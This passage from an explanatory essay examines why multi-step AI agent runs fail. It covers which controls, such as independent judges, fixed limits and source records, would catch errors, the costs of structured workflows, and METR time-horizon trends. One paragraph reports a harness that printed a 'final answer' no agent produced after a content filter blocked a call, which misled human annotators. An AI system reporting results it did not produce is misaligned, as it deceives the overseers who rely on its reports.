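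Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had spread to state that several agents shared.

The study also lists which controls would have reached each error, meaning that the control inspects the right information and can act on the affected state:

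| Control | Share of runs reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rule that ends runs without progress | 40% |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |
| Saved checkpoints | 1% |

Checkpoints rank last because saving a state doesn't detect an error, so something else has to trigger the restore. Recording sources was the most direct control more often than any other, mainly because it would have rejected invented facts.

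These percentages are upper limits. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with a control in place, and a judge that reads the right evidence can still reach the wrong verdict. A judge that missed 40% of the errors, as GPT-6 Sol did with faulty code changes, would catch the error in about 44% of runs instead of 74%. A judge that reads only the latest step's output would do worse, because the contrary evidence may be in an earlier step.

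A separate instance of Claude annotated each run by filling in a form under a written protocol. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well its answers agree with people's, but they did compare its choice of first error with existing human labels for the decisive mistake in the 88 runs. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of those runs. Some difference is reasonable, since the first error need not be the decisive one. The study also covers hardly any side effects, because no action changed a shared or outside system in 92 of the 95 runs. Its results may therefore not carry over to payments.

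A text search of the raw records, independent of the annotation, shows that in 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of these 25 failures. Checks on the agents' steps can't catch an answer that no step produced, but the harness could block any answer that didn't come from a completed step.

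### What the structure costs

Splitting a task into steps can reduce the amount of text the model processes. An agent resends its whole conversation with every call, so 20 calls that each add 1,000 tokens send 210,000 tokens, while 20 separate steps with 2,000 tokens of input each send only 40,000. Caching narrows the difference in cost by making repeated text cheaper. Voting at 3.7 votes per step increases the 20 separate calls to 74 and their 40,000 tokens to 148,000.

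Checks also add delay, because a step can't start until the previous one has passed. If each call takes four seconds and each check by a model judge takes another two, 20 steps take two minutes instead of 80 seconds. The harness can collect votes in parallel, but it must wait for the slowest. Checks by code usually take much less compute, as in Orzechowski and colleagues' file-copying experiment.

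Upkeep may be the larger burden. Every change to a prompt, model or tool means retesting whatever it affects, and someone also has to test the checks themselves. Wan and colleagues required the check for each subtask in their benchmark to fail an agent that did nothing, pass the reference solution, and fail a version of that solution with corrupted evidence. A reviewer still found six ways to make the finished checks misjudge an answer, all due to mistakes in the code. Even a trivial check can go wrong, since one that searches for the text "48210" will reject "48,210".

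A fixed workflow also can't complete tasks that fit none of its paths. A customer might want to keep the cracked kettle and get $10 back, but the refund desk can only approve or deny a claim, so a person has to take over. If 8% of 10,000 monthly requests needed this and each took five minutes, the shop would need about 67 hours of staff time a month. Tighter rules can block more legitimate work. In Sankar and colleagues' test, a read-only policy cut success on legitimate tasks by about three quarters.

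Finally, information gets lost between steps. The desk's extraction step passes on an order number and a reason, and neither field has room for the electric shock. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that a single ideal decision maker with all the information can outperform a chain of steps that pass their conclusions to each other, if no new information arrives along the way. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also note in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that summarising or discarding information between steps can introduce errors.

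Unlike an ideal decision maker, a language model can be swayed by irrelevant text. Narrowing the context can remove these distractions, but it can also remove a relevant fact, because the developer has to decide in advance what is relevant. The harness can reduce this risk by including the customer's original message in a later check.

### Fixed workflows compared with free-running agents

A free-running agent chooses its own next step, so it can respond to something the developer didn't foresee. The experiments that come closest to a direct comparison have mixed results.

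Fixed workflows did well where a written procedure already determined which steps to take. On average, Xu, Guo and colleagues' compiled workflows solved far more cases than the same models working freely from the original text. But working from the text gave better results in two comparisons, one with Qwen3-235B in warehouse inspection and the other against a coding agent's programs in the medical workflow. A model with the whole procedure in its context can sometimes work around a gap that a fixed program repeats in every run.

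Qi and colleagues' result on OSWorld also favours code-controlled loops, but the two systems compared differed in other ways too. Models solved the Towers of Hanoi in a million separately checked moves, after models that wrote out whole solutions had failed. An agent that can run code would probably do better than either approach, because a short program solves the puzzle without a million model calls.

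Free-running agents can also get through long tasks. In tests by Wan and colleagues, agents running in a plain loop, without a planner or special retry logic, passed most of the 20-segment chains. The share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts varied by seven percentage points between models, while the share solved in all five varied by 44, so the models differed much more in reliability than in what they could do at their best. Someone who can pick the best of five results could use almost any of these models, but someone running a workflow unattended would have to choose more carefully. Wan and colleagues did not test a fixed workflow on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether one would have done better.

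Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because an agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software around the model. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, and they consider it an open problem how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. A test that compares an agent with a workflow may therefore mostly measure which team built better software.

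### Whether better models will make the structure unnecessary

Much of this structure makes up for models' weaknesses, which are shrinking. Dividing a task into 20 small steps for this year's model may hold back next year's, which could do the whole task in one go and also notice the electric shock.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under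 human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A 50% success rate is far too low for unattended payments, so the time horizons at higher success rates matter more here. METR fits a logistic curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, then reads off the task lengths at which success is 50% and 80% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

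These two points are enough to estimate the rest of the curve. If the odds of success depend on the logarithm of task length, the horizon at success rate p is

h(p) = h(50%) × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve, about 0.81 for GPT-5. The table applies the formula to GPT-5 and to a model with a 27-hour horizon, assuming the same steepness:

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
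|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 5 hours (estimate) |
| 90% | 9 minutes (estimate) | 1.8 hours (estimate) |
| 99% | 30 seconds (estimate) | 6 minutes (estimate) |

The 99% row is especially uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift these horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

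The steady growth in horizons supports the case against structure. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. By the formula, the 99% horizon is about eight doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about two and a half years at the current pace. The average also hides tasks on which a model is already dependable. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. An operator who could tell these groups apart could have relied on GPT-5 for some tasks much longer than 25 minutes.

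It is less clear how far the horizons apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that code can check, and the organisation found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But when the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

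Figures from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. The estimate for the strongest model in September, based on a general index of benchmark scores, was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam matched the models on both sides, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

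The benchmark side of this comparison is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and the 26.7 hours is far above the five hours the formula gives. The company figures may also understate what the models can do. If more than a fifth of the tasks staff delegate are impossible as described, even a perfect model can't reach 80%. Still, a team that plans to remove its checks because of a benchmark horizon should first measure success on its own tasks.

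Some of the structure would remain useful even with a perfect model. The payment service would still need idempotency keys, because a caller can't prevent every duplicate request, however good its model is. The cap on refunds limits the damage if the shop is wrong to trust its model. But voting, narrow contexts and very small steps mainly compensate for model errors. With each new model, the shop can remove one of them at a time, run the same test cases and keep only those that still improve the results.

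The evidence on the two sides also comes from different kinds of work. METR's long tasks are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A developer could hardly write a fixed workflow for such debugging, so the growing time horizons are good evidence for using agents there. The experiments with checked steps mostly cover known procedures with exact records, such as filling orders, copying files and moving disks, and they provide little evidence about open-ended research.

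If a person needs six minutes to decide a claim at the refund desk, then by the formula a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 99% chance of deciding it correctly. At 10,000 claims a month, about a hundred decisions would still be wrong each month.
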